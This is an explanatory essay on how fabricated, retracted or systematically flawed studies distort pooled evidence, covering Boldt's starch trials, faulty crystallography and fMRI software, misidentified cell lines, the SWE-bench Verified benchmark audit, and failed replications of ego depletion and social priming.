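Hydroxyethyl starch is a solution made from plant starch that doctors put into the veins of patients who have lost blood or fluid. It expands blood volume more effectively than salt water and costs less than albumin, a natural protein used the same way. Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, was a leading specialist in these fluids and advocated starch, according to the *BMJ* feature *Boldt* (2013). There were already grounds for concern, including a 1992 warning about kidney failure described in *Reporting bias in trials of volume resuscitation with hydroxyethyl starch* (Wiedermann, 2014).

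Boldt's misconduct came to light in 2010. The next year, journal editors announced that they were retracting 88 of his papers because he had no ethical approval for the research. Investigators also found that he had fabricated data, and his hospital in Ludwigshafen dismissed him.

Zarychanski, Abou-Setta and colleagues (2013), in *Association of hydroxyethyl starch administration with mortality and acute kidney injury*, pooled trials in critically ill patients with and without Boldt's trials. Across all 10,880 patients, the risk ratio for death was 1.07 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.14). Excluding Boldt's seven trials, which had only 590 patients, raised it slightly to 1.09 (1.02 to 1.17) and made the increase in deaths statistically significant. With those trials excluded, the starch groups also had 27% more kidney failure.

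Journals had not yet retracted those seven trials. Zarychanski and colleagues say the retractions concerned Boldt's later research, and the *BMJ* feature *Boldt* dates the 88 withdrawn papers to 1999 or later. A reviewer who excluded only retracted papers would have kept all seven.

Boldt's trials had little weight in 2013 because much larger trials had appeared, including one with 7,000 patients. Their effect was probably greater when there was less other evidence. *Mortality after hydroxyethyl starch 130/0.4 infusion* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which six of his retracted trials gave a risk ratio of 0.73, against 0.95 for the other trials. However, Retraction Watch's *Does scientific misconduct cause patient harm* (2013) reports that a Cochrane systematic review had found that including or excluding Boldt's studies made no difference.

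It is hard to tell how much of starch's popularity was due to Boldt. Wiedermann says many attribute its widespread use to manufacturers' successful marketing. Hartog, Skupin and colleagues (2012), in *Systematic analysis of hydroxyethyl starch (HES) reviews*, argued that a growing number of poor reviews had drowned out the good meta-analyses.

Large trials later changed the official advice. *Starch Wars* describes a 2008 German trial that found more kidney injury with starch, and two 2012 trials in which more patients given starch needed dialysis or similar treatment. In one of the 2012 trials, more of them also died. In June 2013 the European Medicines Agency's safety committee recommended suspending starch products, and the US regulator added its strongest type of warning.

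Journals are still retracting Boldt's papers. Retraction Watch counted 184 retractions by July 2023 (*The new retraction record holder is a German anesthesiologist, with 184*, 2023) and 240 by 2026 (*Now, 240*, 2026). Many of the later retractions followed a recommendation from the University of Giessen, his former employer, that journals retract every article for which he was the responsible author, even without clear signs of falsification.

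In 2026 journals retracted several of Boldt's review articles because they relied on trials that other journals had retracted. Martin Tramèr, a former editor of the *European Journal of Anaesthesiology*, called it a mystery that the journal had withdrawn eight articles his team had chosen not to retract 15 years earlier. He also asked why a review should be retracted for its references so long after the scandal. But a review can mislead doctors as easily as a trial can, and later papers were still citing these articles. One of the eight, a 2009 trial report, had 72 citations, 62 of them from 2011 or later.

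### How often retracted trials change pooled results

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem across medicine in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. Their study, known as VITALITY, started from 1,330 retracted randomised trials. They followed citations to find 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of these trials, then recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses from those reviews without the retracted trials.

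Removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of the pooled effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, changed its statistical significance in 16.0%, and did both in 3.9%. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. Meta-analyses with few trials were the most vulnerable. The odds of a reversal were 2.6 times as high with ten trials as with twenty or more.

The worst-affected meta-analyses came from 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents cited evidence from those reviews. These citations do not show that the guidelines' recommendations were wrong. In one of the reviews, droperidol, an anti-sickness drug, looked worse than a rival at preventing nausea across 19 trials, but about as good in the three that remained after retractions. The guideline that cited the review did not use this result. The review also pooled eight trials on whether droperidol causes dizziness, and journals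 retracted all eight. The guideline cited valid meta-analyses as grounds for calling the safety of anti-sickness drugs "well established".

It is also unclear how much of the change was due to false data. Removing trials with data problems changed statistical significance in 15.7% of meta-analyses, and removing trials retracted for other reasons changed it in 16.0%. Dropping any trial from a small meta-analysis can make a borderline result gain or lose significance, so Xu and colleagues may have partly measured the fragility of small meta-analyses. Comparing these results with the effect of removing sound trials of similar size would help separate this fragility from the effect of false data.

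Other estimates are lower. GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, summarises a 2025 study by Possamai and colleagues in which removing retracted studies changed the significance of 18 of 173 meta-analyses (about 10%). *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, by Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, cites an analysis of 50 meta-analyses that found little influence.

*Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* (Lyu, Matbouriahi and colleagues, 2026) found that six authors had co-written 290 of the 1,330 retracted trials in VITALITY, including 119 by Boldt. Trials by these six took a median of 14 years to be retracted, against about 16 months for the rest, which gave reviewers much longer to include them.

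Retracting a trial often doesn't stop reviews from using it. Of the 847 reviews, 324 appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

VITALITY also covers only trials that journals have retracted. Lyu and colleagues cite a check of 95 trials in Cochrane reviews. The check raised some concerns about the trustworthiness of 24 trials and serious concerns about another six. Journals had retracted or attached a warning to only two of those 30.

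## Faulty software, cell lines and benchmarks shared by many studies

A common-cause error is a correlated error that comes from a shared instrument, such as a computer program, a stock of cells or a set of test problems. A meta-analysis treats each trial as a separate test of a treatment, so enough honest trials can outweigh a faked one, but adding honest studies does not correct an error in an instrument they all use.

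A small calculation shows how much a shared tool weakens agreement as evidence. Suppose a study always finds an effect that exists, and also finds one 5% of the time when there is nothing there. A positive result is then 20 times as likely if the effect is real, and three positive results from independent studies are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 times as likely. Now suppose that all three studies use the same program, and that there is a 10% chance it has a fault that produces the effect whatever the truth. The three results are then only

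1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05³) ≈ 10

times as likely if the effect is real. Further studies with the same program cannot raise that figure above 10, however many there are.

### Geoffrey Chang's inverted proteins

Geoffrey Chang, of the Scripps Research Institute in California, became known for working out the shapes of transporters, proteins that pump substances across cell membranes. Some transporters pump out antibiotics or cancer drugs, which makes bacteria and tumours resistant to treatment. Transporters are greasy and very hard to crystallise, so few laboratories could attempt the work. In September 2001 Chang and a colleague published the structure of MsbA, a transporter from the bacterium *E. coli*, in *Science*.

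Crystallographers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and record the spots where the scattered rays land. The brightness of the spots alone is not enough to locate the atoms, so Chang's team also soaked heavy atoms such as mercury into their crystals. Heavy atoms make the two spots in certain pairs differ slightly in brightness, and crystallographers use which spot is brighter to tell the true structure from its mirror image. Chang's laboratory converted the brightness readings for the next step with its own program, which swapped the two readings in every pair.

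*Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) explains how such a simple mistake could go undetected. The data always allow two arrangements of the heavy atoms, one the mirror image of the other. With correct data, only the true arrangement gives a readable map of the protein. If the readings are swapped, the mirror-image arrangement gives the readable map instead, and that map shows a mirror image of the protein. When Jeffrey swapped the readings in two sound datasets from other proteins, the usual quality statistics barely changed, so Chang's team could not have caught the error from them.

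A sharper map would have exposed the error. Protein chains coil into spirals that turn to the right, but in a mirror-image map they turn to the left. Jeffrey could see the direction clearly at a resolution of 3.8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), but it was very hard to make out at 4.5, the resolution of the 2001 map. Chang's team therefore fitted a normal protein into a mirror-image map and put nearly every atom in the wrong place. They also joined some of the spirals together incorrectly. The finished model matched the X-ray data poorly, and they blamed this on disorder in the crystal. To improve the match, they fitted 16 copies of the protein at once, which let the model fit the data more closely without making it any more correct.

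By the end of 2005 Chang's team had published two more MsbA structures, from other bacteria, and two structures of an unrelated transporter called EmrE. The MsbA structures seemed to confirm one another because each paper had its own X-ray data, but the team had used the same program throughout. Jeffrey argues that the earlier structures also influenced how the team interpreted each new map.

Other researchers had evidence against the structures from the start. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of transporters in London, told Gawrylewski, in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Biochemical experiments suggested a different shape, but nobody else had an image of the whole protein. Third Bit's *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007) quotes the biochemist Gregory Petsko as writing that a number of scientists had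 been unable to publish results that seemed to contradict Chang's structures. Petsko also knew of at least one researcher whose grant application was rejected because his data disagreed with them.

In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher, working in Switzerland, published a much sharper structure of a related transporter. According to *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions*, one spiral in it was flipped by 180 degrees compared with Chang's. Chang traced the discrepancy to his program, and he and his colleagues retracted three papers from *Science* that December. *A Scientist's Nightmare* (*Science*, 2006) reported that two papers in other journals also contained wrong structures, and these were retracted in 2007. The error in the first paper went undetected for five years.

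The five papers had 729 citations by then. That total includes background citations, but Chang accepted that some people had used his structures to reach incorrect results, and he apologised to them. Higgins thought the episode reflected well on science, and it shows that an independent structure can settle such a question quickly. But for five years he and others had good reasons for doubt and no effective way to act on them.

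### Brain-imaging software

Jeffrey advised using widely distributed, well-tested programs instead of home-made ones. Doing so would probably have prevented Chang's error, but a fault in popular software can affect many more papers.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. A scan divides the brain into many thousands of small cubes called voxels, and some of them will appear active by chance. Researchers therefore often look for clusters, groups of neighbouring voxels that all pass a threshold. They use software to calculate how big a cluster chance would usually produce, and they count bigger ones as real activity.

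In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested these calculations on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They ran 3 million analyses on randomly chosen groups, treating the scans as if the people had been doing a task. Nobody had done the task, so any significant cluster had to be false. The software should have produced at least one such cluster in about 5% of analyses, but the three most common packages did so in up to 70%.

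*Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), an earlier version of the work, explains why. The software assumes that the similarity of noise between voxels falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans the similarity extends further, so noise forms large clusters more often than the software allows for. One package, AFNI, also had a 15-year-old bug that made its results look more significant than they were, which its developers fixed in May 2015. The false clusters appeared most often in the posterior cingulate, a region towards the back of the brain, because the signal there is unusually smooth. Several laboratories could therefore report activity in the same place and appear to have replicated one another, when they had only repeated the software's error.

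The 2016 paper claimed to question the validity of about 40,000 fMRI studies, which was a large overestimate. In NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols wrote that he regretted the number and made a rough estimate of his own. Of about 40,000 papers, he reckoned that 80% contained original data, 59% of those corrected for making many tests, 79% of those used clusters, and 24% of those used the lenient threshold that caused the worst errors:

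40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

The journal at first refused to publish a correction because it concerned interpretation and not fact, but relented in July 2016 and published one the next month. A follow-up paper, *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018), estimated that at least 10% of 23,000 studies had used the lenient threshold.

The 70% figure came from settings that few studies use, and according to BrainFacts' *Are fMRI data analysis methods reliable*, 10% to 20% was more typical for a common type of analysis. The 70% is the chance that an analysis contains at least one false cluster, not the share of reported clusters that are false. A reply, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argued that the method fails only with a lenient threshold and that specialists already knew this. Nichols found that a strict threshold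 gave far fewer false positives, but the rate was still almost always above 5%. He thinks strong effects in the affected papers will probably hold up and weak ones may be noise. He also estimated that about 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests, which can produce even more false positives.

### Misidentified cell lines

A cell line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, so researchers can share it for decades. The best known, HeLa, came from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer in 1951. If a few HeLa cells get into another culture, they can take it over while the culture keeps its old label. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* recounts that Stanley Gartler showed in 1967 that HeLa had taken over 18 supposedly different lines, and that colleagues reacted with disbelief and resentment.

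Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, tried to count the papers that used misidentified cell lines. They took 451 lines that an international committee lists as misidentified, with no genuine stock known to exist, and searched for articles that named one of these lines or cited the paper that introduced it. The search found 32,755 articles, which had been cited more than 500,000 times in total. More than half of the articles dated from 2000 or later. Up to 10% may have been included wrongly, but the search also missed any articles that named the cells only in the main text.

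Researchers introduced one of these lines, ALVA-31, as a prostate cancer line in 1993, and in 2001 others found that it was identical to an older prostate line, PC-3. A team later repeated its ALVA-31 work in PC-3 to check that a finding was not peculiar to ALVA-31 cells. This looked like an independent check, but both experiments used the same line. *Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification* reports tests of six widely used lines for adenoid cystic carcinoma, a rare cancer, and none came from a patient with the disease. Three were HeLa cells, so any agreement among them was not evidence about adenoid cystic carcinoma. Of the other three, one was human bladder cancer, one came from mice and one from rats.

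Horbach and Halffman accept that many of the 32,755 articles contain no serious error. Some experiments need only a human cell of some kind, and the data may still be valid for the cells actually used. Many of the half-million citations will also be background citations. The 32,755 figure is the number of papers that need checking, and nobody has estimated how many of them reached a false conclusion.

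### SWE-bench Verified

Companies that build AI models compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with automatic scoring. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software faults from public code projects. For each one, a model receives a description of the fault and writes a fix, which must pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version and removed the unfair ones. It became a standard measure of progress in AI coding.

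In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that the tests were still unreliable. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, such as a function name not given in the description. In another 18.8% the tests checked for features not specified in the description.

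The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble solving, not to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full set. If all of them were impossible, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best reported score had reached 80.9%. An audit of failures also cannot find tests that accept a wrong fix, so it would miss flaws that inflated scores.

The benchmark had a second fault, which inflated scores. Its problems and solutions are public, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some of them from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve fairly. Rising scores at several companies were not separate evidence that AI coding was improving, because they all depended on the same tests and on training data that contained some of the answers. Models may well have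 improved, but the benchmark could no longer measure by how much.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which it has since audited as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the leading models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### Getting the correction to everyone who used the tool

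Fixing a shared tool protects only future work. All three brain-imaging packages now support a safer test, which shuffles the data to see how large a cluster can arise by chance. But Eklund and colleagues wrote in their correction that researchers probably cannot redo the faulty older analyses, because the field has archived and shared data so poorly. Nichols wants researchers to deposit their complete statistical maps, so that others can reassess old results when a method turns out to be faulty.

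Users may also never hear that a tool is faulty. Of 22 articles that referred to the cell line ALVA-31 after it was reported as misidentified, 20 used the cells, and only two mentioned the problem. Some researchers were still using it in 2016, fifteen years after the report. Checks before publication help. *Cell line authentication* reports on 747 manuscripts that went through such a check, about 65% of which arrived without valid documents for their cells. The editors eventually got documents for three quarters of the cell lines, and found that 5.2% of all the lines were misidentified.

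Horbach and Halffman propose adding a short notice to each affected published paper, naming the cells the researchers actually used. They oppose retracting all of these papers because most of the mistakes were honest, the data may still be useful, and some scientists have more than a hundred affected papers. They also want a provenance record for every cell line, listing its origin, its identity tests and the experiments that used it. If a line turned out to be misidentified, researchers could use the record to find the affected studies instead of searching half a century of literature for the line's name.

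## Ego depletion and social priming in psychology

Researchers studied ego depletion and social priming, two popular topics in psychology, with many different tasks in separate laboratories. They had no shared tool that could cause errors across many studies, as a program could in brain imaging or a stock of cells could in cell-line research. For over a decade, nearly all of their published results agreed, but the effects mostly shrank to almost nothing when other researchers ran much larger experiments.

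### The evidence for ego depletion

Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so people who have just used some of it have less left for the next task. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and three co-authors introduced the idea in their 1998 paper *Ego depletion*. In the first experiment, people who had to eat radishes instead of tempting chocolates later gave up on unsolvable puzzles sooner than people who had not had to control what they ate. In a second experiment, making a meaningful personal choice reduced persistence in a similar way.

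Later researchers kept the same basic design. One group does a task that demands self-control while the other does an easy version of it, and then both groups do a second task that demands self-control. Almost any pair of tasks fits this design, so new variations were easy to produce. By 2014 researchers had published more than 200 tests, and the 1998 paper now has nearly 4,000 citations.

In 2010 the health psychologist Martin Hagger and his colleagues pooled 198 of these tests, with 10,782 participants in total, and reported an average effect of d = 0.62. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. At 0.62, the average person in the depleted group does worse than about 73% of the other group. According to *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control* (Carter and McCullough, 2014), Hagger's team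 calculated that it would take 50,445 unpublished experiments with an average effect of zero to cancel the result, and concluded that this many were highly unlikely to exist.

Hagger's own laboratory had already struggled to replicate the effect. He recalls in *Developing an open science ‘mindset’* that he and his colleague Nikos Chatzisarantis decided to carry out the meta-analysis because they noticed how many other laboratories had succeeded. The meta-analysis included only published studies, so it missed other laboratories' unpublished failures.

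### How a hundred null experiments can look like a discovery

The 198 tests had about 54 participants each on average, or 27 per group. Suppose psychologists run 100 experiments of this size on an effect that does not exist. With the usual threshold for statistical significance, about five will be significant by chance. Half of those will point in the wrong direction, which leaves two or three that seem to show the effect. If journals print only those, every experiment in the small published literature will seem to support the effect.

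The published experiments will also make the effect look large. With 27 people per group, a difference has to reach about d = 0.55 to be significant, so no smaller estimate is published. The estimates that pass this threshold average about 0.65, although the true effect is zero. The threshold depends on the number of participants and not on the tasks, so it can by itself make experiments with very different tasks agree.

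Publication bias of this kind could not have produced the ego-depletion literature by itself. At 2.5 successes per 100 experiments, researchers would have had to run about 6,000 experiments to get the 151 significant results in the 2010 meta-analysis. Researchers can get many more false positives by analysing their data flexibly. They may measure several outcomes and report only those that worked, check the results partway through and stop if they are significant, or drop participants after seeing the data. Carter and McCullough cite a survey of psychologists that put the prevalence of these practices at 78%, 72% and 62%, respectively.

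Here is what the first two practices do to the 100 null experiments, assuming that the outcomes are unrelated to one another:

| What the researcher does | Chance of a false positive in the expected direction | Apparent successes in 100 experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measures one outcome and analyses it once | 2.5% | 2 or 3 |
| Measures three outcomes and reports any that worked | 1 − 0.975³ ≈ 7% | 7 |
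| Also checks halfway and stops if any outcome has worked | 1 − 0.958³ ≈ 12% | 12 |

The 0.958 in the last row reflects the extra look at the data, which raises the chance of a false positive on each outcome from 2.5% to about 4.2%. At 12 successes per 100, it would take about 1,260 experiments to produce 151 significant results. That is still a lot of experiments, but dropping participants after the fact would reduce the number further, and so would a small real effect. Carter and McCullough describe a simulation in which publication bias made a true effect of zero look like d = 0.35, and flexible analysis raised the apparent effect to 0.48.

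Flexible analysis also undermines the reassurance that Hagger's team took from the figure of 50,445. That calculation covers only unpublished null results, not those that researchers turned into positive results and published as evidence for the effect.

Many follow-up studies are conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different method, rather than close replications, which follow the original method as exactly as possible. Conceptual replications can show that an effect holds beyond one laboratory procedure. When one fails, though, the researcher can blame the new method instead of doubting the original finding. If 100 laboratories each test a nonexistent effect in a new way and 12 succeed, the field gains what look like 12 confirmations under different conditions, while the other 88 laboratories may each conclude that they chose the wrong task. Hagger's laboratory similarly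 gave more weight to other people's successes than to its own failures.

### Correcting the average for bias

Carter and McCullough had also failed to produce the effect. They consulted the 2010 meta-analysis to design a better experiment, and ended up reanalysing its data. They first compared the number of significant results with the number expected. If the true effect were 0.62, experiments this small would reach significance about 55% of the time, so about 109 of the 198 should have been significant, but 151 were.

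Carter and McCullough then looked at how the results varied with the size of the experiments. Small experiments give imprecise estimates, which scatter widely around the true effect. If nobody suppresses any results, the average should be about the same for small experiments as for large ones. In the ego-depletion data, the less precise experiments reported larger effects. Carter and McCullough fitted a line to the data and extended it to a hypothetical experiment with perfect precision, where the predicted effect was −0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.02). They concluded that the effect was not distinguishable from zero.

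Small experiments can report larger effects for reasons other than publication bias, for example if they use more demanding tasks. Carter and McCullough checked one likely explanation of this kind by grouping the experiments by the type of self-control in the second task, and smaller experiments reported larger effects in all four groups. The correction also did well on a set of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator, for which the answer was known. The average effect was 0.31 in all 74 trials and 0.41 in the 50 that were published. Applied to the published trials alone, the method gave 0.29.

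But the formula behind the −0.10 tends to underestimate nonzero effects. A related formula, meant for cases where some effect clearly exists, gave 0.25 for ego depletion. The reanalysis was therefore good evidence against an effect of 0.62 and weaker evidence against a small one. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2014), in *It is premature to regard the ego-depletion effect as “Too Incredible”*, argued against giving up on the effect so soon.

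In 2015 Carter and other colleagues published a new meta-analysis that applied stricter rules and included unpublished studies. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, they found a reliable effect only where the second task was a standardised test. *How to Make Nothing Out of Something*, a defence of the theory, objects that they discarded most of the relevant published work and relied on unpublished studies from a small group of investigators. It adds that their broadest analysis still gave an average effect of 0.43. But that average was not corrected for publication bias, so it could not rule out that bias had inflated the published results. New experiments, reported whatever their outcome, were a better way to settle the matter.

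### The tests of 2016 and 2021

Some smaller groups had already tried to replicate ego depletion. *Failure to Replicate Depletion of Self-Control* reported four studies in 2014 that used some of the most common tasks in the literature and found no effect. Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues (2016) also found no effect in *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences*. They preregistered their experiment, publishing their study and analysis plans before collecting data.

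Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led a much bigger preregistered test, published in 2016, with 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. The estimated effect was d = 0.04. In the first task, participants picked out the letter "e" in text, following complicated rules in the depletion group and a simple rule in the other group. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, pointed out that in Baumeister's version everyone first crosses out every "e", so the depletion group must later overcome a habit. The 2016 version did not include this step.

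Baumeister and his long-time collaborator Kathleen Vohs also rejected the method, although they had approved it beforehand. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* quotes their explanation that discussions had stalled and they "felt pressured to come up with something quickly". They promised their own multi-site test with tasks they trusted.

Vohs led that test with Brandon Schmeichel, another specialist in the subject. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, asked experts on ego depletion to propose suitable tasks, and the participating laboratories rated them. This made it harder to blame the tasks afterwards. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people with one of two procedures:

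- Twenty laboratories used the letter-crossing task with the habit-forming step, then measured how long people persisted at tracing figures, two of which were impossible.
- Sixteen had people write a story about a trip, with or without a ban on words containing "a" or "n". Participants then answered questions that required careful estimates, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

Analysts without a stake in the theory ran the main tests before Vohs and Schmeichel saw the data. They found d = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were 4.4 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of about 0.30, roughly halfway between the 2010 and 2016 estimates.

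Vohs and colleagues could be criticized for excluding 30% of participants, far more than they expected, although they had set the exclusion rules in advance. Including everyone gave d = 0.08, which was statistically significant but still tiny. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argued that the project was not evidence in either direction.

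A separate project, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), did find a small effect. It repeated an earlier preregistered experiment in 12 laboratories with 1,775 people. Participants first took the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of the ink while ignoring the word printed in it. They then did a task that required looking away from a target instead of towards it. The original experiment had found a medium-sized effect. The new estimate was 0.10, or 0.16 after the researchers removed people who may have answered at random.

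An effect of 0.10 may be real, but the older experiments were very unlikely to detect it. An experiment needs about 3,100 participants for an 80% chance of finding an effect that small, and those in the 2010 meta-analysis averaged 54. Unbiased experiments of that size would have found it about one time in twenty, but three quarters of the published ones reported a significant result.

### Baumeister's defence and the work built on the effect

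Baumeister still defends ego depletion. In *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), he and his co-authors wrote that its replicability "has now been well established". They said methods had improved, mainly because experimenters now use longer and stronger first tasks to make sure participants are tired.

Long mental effort plausibly wears people out, and the 2021 data give this defence some support. The demanding tasks made people only a little more tired (d = 0.24), and the depletion effect seemed larger among those who reported more fatigue. But participants rated their fatigue after the second task, so their answers may partly reflect how that task had gone. The difficulty of the first task fits the defence less well. Participants found the restricted story-writing task far harder than the unrestricted version (d = 3.09), but the restriction had almost no effect on the estimation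 questions (d = 0.01).

The defence also concerns a narrower claim than the original one. The early papers reported that short acts of self-control, such as turning down chocolate for a few minutes, were enough to cause depletion. If only long and exhausting tasks cause it, the short experiments that make up much of the older literature still lack support. *Cognitive Reserve?*, a review published in December 2024, judged the evidence for ego depletion to be weak.

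Other researchers had built on the ego depletion effect as if it were settled. In *What Is Ego Depletion?* (2012), Michael Inzlicht and Schmeichel noted that over 100 experiments supported the model and said it was time to work out its mechanism. They proposed that exerting self-control reduces people's motivation for the next task. In the 2021 test, which Schmeichel co-led, motivation did not differ between the groups.

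Another influential study reported in 2010 that depletion affects only people who believe that willpower is limited. It had 60 participants, and *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?* (Carruth, Ramos and Miyake, 2023) describes its statistical evidence as "on shaky ground". Vohs and colleagues measured the same belief and found that it made no difference. Both proposals were explanations of when or why depletion happens, so they depended on the effect being real. Researchers also tested self-control exercises as an aid to losing weight or giving up smoking, but the results of those trials did not depend on whether the effect was real.

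Carter and McCullough published their reanalysis about 16 years after the 1998 paper, and Vohs and colleagues published their test 23 years after it. By then most of the large effect estimates had not held up, but Baumeister was still extending the theory with new work on planning, decision-making and the workplace.

### Bargh's walking-speed study and its replication

Social priming is the claim that an incidental cue, such as a word in a puzzle, can change how people later think or behave without their noticing. In one well-known experiment, people primed with the word "professor" did 13% better at trivia than people primed with "soccer hooligans".

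In 1996, John Bargh and two colleagues published the study that did most to popularise the idea. Participants rearranged scrambled sentences, some of which, for one group, contained words associated with old age. An assistant with a stopwatch then timed them as they walked down a hallway to leave. Those who had seen the old-age words walked more slowly, and almost none reported noticing a connection. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 30 people each time.

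Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, found only two replications of the result in the sixteen years since, neither of them exact. In one, people saw examples of fast or slow animals, such as cheetahs and turtles, and then judged the speed of a character drawn on paper, so their own walking was not measured. The other measured walking, but its timing was imprecise, as in the original study.

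Doyen's team tested 120 students in Brussels and timed them with hidden infrared sensors. Students who had seen the old-age words took 6.27 seconds to walk the hallway, and the others took 6.39. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the predicted slowing.

In a second experiment, the team led five experimenters to expect primed participants to walk slowly and five others to expect them to walk fast. When the experimenters expected slow walking, the sensors showed that primed participants were slower than unprimed ones, at 6.95 seconds against 6.52. When they expected fast walking, the sensors showed no difference, but the experimenters' stopwatches recorded the primed participants as faster. Expectations therefore seemed to affect both the participants and the timekeeping. Bargh's timekeeper had not known who was primed, but the person who handed out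 the puzzles could have known. But the second experiment had only 50 participants and ten experimenters, so this explanation needs replication as much as Bargh's result did.

### Kahneman's change of mind

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist with a Nobel prize in economics, presented priming results in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) and told readers that they had no choice but to believe them. In September 2012 he sent priming researchers an open letter warning that he saw "a train wreck looming" and urging leading laboratories to restore confidence by replicating one another's work.

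In 2017 Kahneman admitted, in a comment on a blog post about his book, that he had placed too much faith in studies with too few participants. He had thought that a large body of work in good journals obliged him to accept a surprising conclusion. He noted the irony that his first paper with Amos Tversky had been about people's misplaced trust in small samples. He still thought that behaviour could be primed, though less strongly and reliably than he had written. Kahneman knew the statistics well, but he was misled because he relied on the number of published studies, which is weak evidence that an effect is real if journals print mostly successes.

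### What close replications of priming have found

Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) made the most systematic count of replications in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*. They searched the literature up to 2020 and found 70 close replications of 49 priming findings. The original studies averaged 63 participants, and the replications averaged 434.

| Who ran the replication | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average effect (d) |
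| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A team with at least one original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| An independent team | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

If all the effects were zero, one or two of the 52 independent replications would be expected to succeed by luck, and the chance of none succeeding would be about 27%. The results are therefore what one would expect if there were no effect. Preregistered replications also succeeded less often than the others (1 of 27, compared with 11 of 43).

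Supporters of priming have suggested that independent replications failed because outsiders lack the original researchers' skill, or because the effects depend on subtle conditions. Mac Giolla and colleagues point out that more than 160 researchers took part in these replications, so the skill would have to be very rare. All 52 attempts would have had to miss the right conditions. This does not prove that the original researchers did anything wrong in their own replications, but the same team may repeat the same mistake, as with Karen Ashe's repeated detections of Aβ∗56.

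Meta-analyses of the published work are much more favorable to priming. One from 2023 concluded that the effect is real and survives the best corrections for bias. Another, from 2016, covered 133 studies and put the average effect at 0.33 to 0.35. Replication Index, a blog by a critic of the field, describes a 2022 reanalysis of the same 133 studies. The reanalysis estimated that 5.9% of all the experiments researchers had run, including unpublished ones, would reach significance, compared with 5% by chance alone. The blog adds that this does not show that priming effects don't exist, only that two decades of studies have failed to establish them.

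The strongest objection to such a broad dismissal comes from Sherman and Rivers (2021), who say in *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming* that other priming effects are robust. In semantic priming, for example, people recognise the word "doctor" faster after seeing "nurse", and this effect is not in dispute here. In *A Final Word on Train Wrecks*, their reply to critics, Sherman and Rivers accept that social priming research had problems but object that replicating hand-picked studies is not a systematic test. The count by Mac Giolla and colleagues partly answers this, since it covers 49 different findings, though researchers still chose which findings to replicate. It also leaves out experiments that compare each person with themselves under different primes, because too few of these report the necessary statistics.

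The claim that a few words can noticeably change what people do has lost its support. Doyen's team published their failed replication of the walking-speed study sixteen years after the original, but the original remained far more widely cited, with 5,938 citations by October 2021 compared with 757 for the replication, according to FORRT's *Replications & Reversals*. Mac Giolla and colleagues say that convincing sceptics that social priming exists will probably require successful replications by independent teams.

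## Long-undetected errors in mathematics and machine-checked proof

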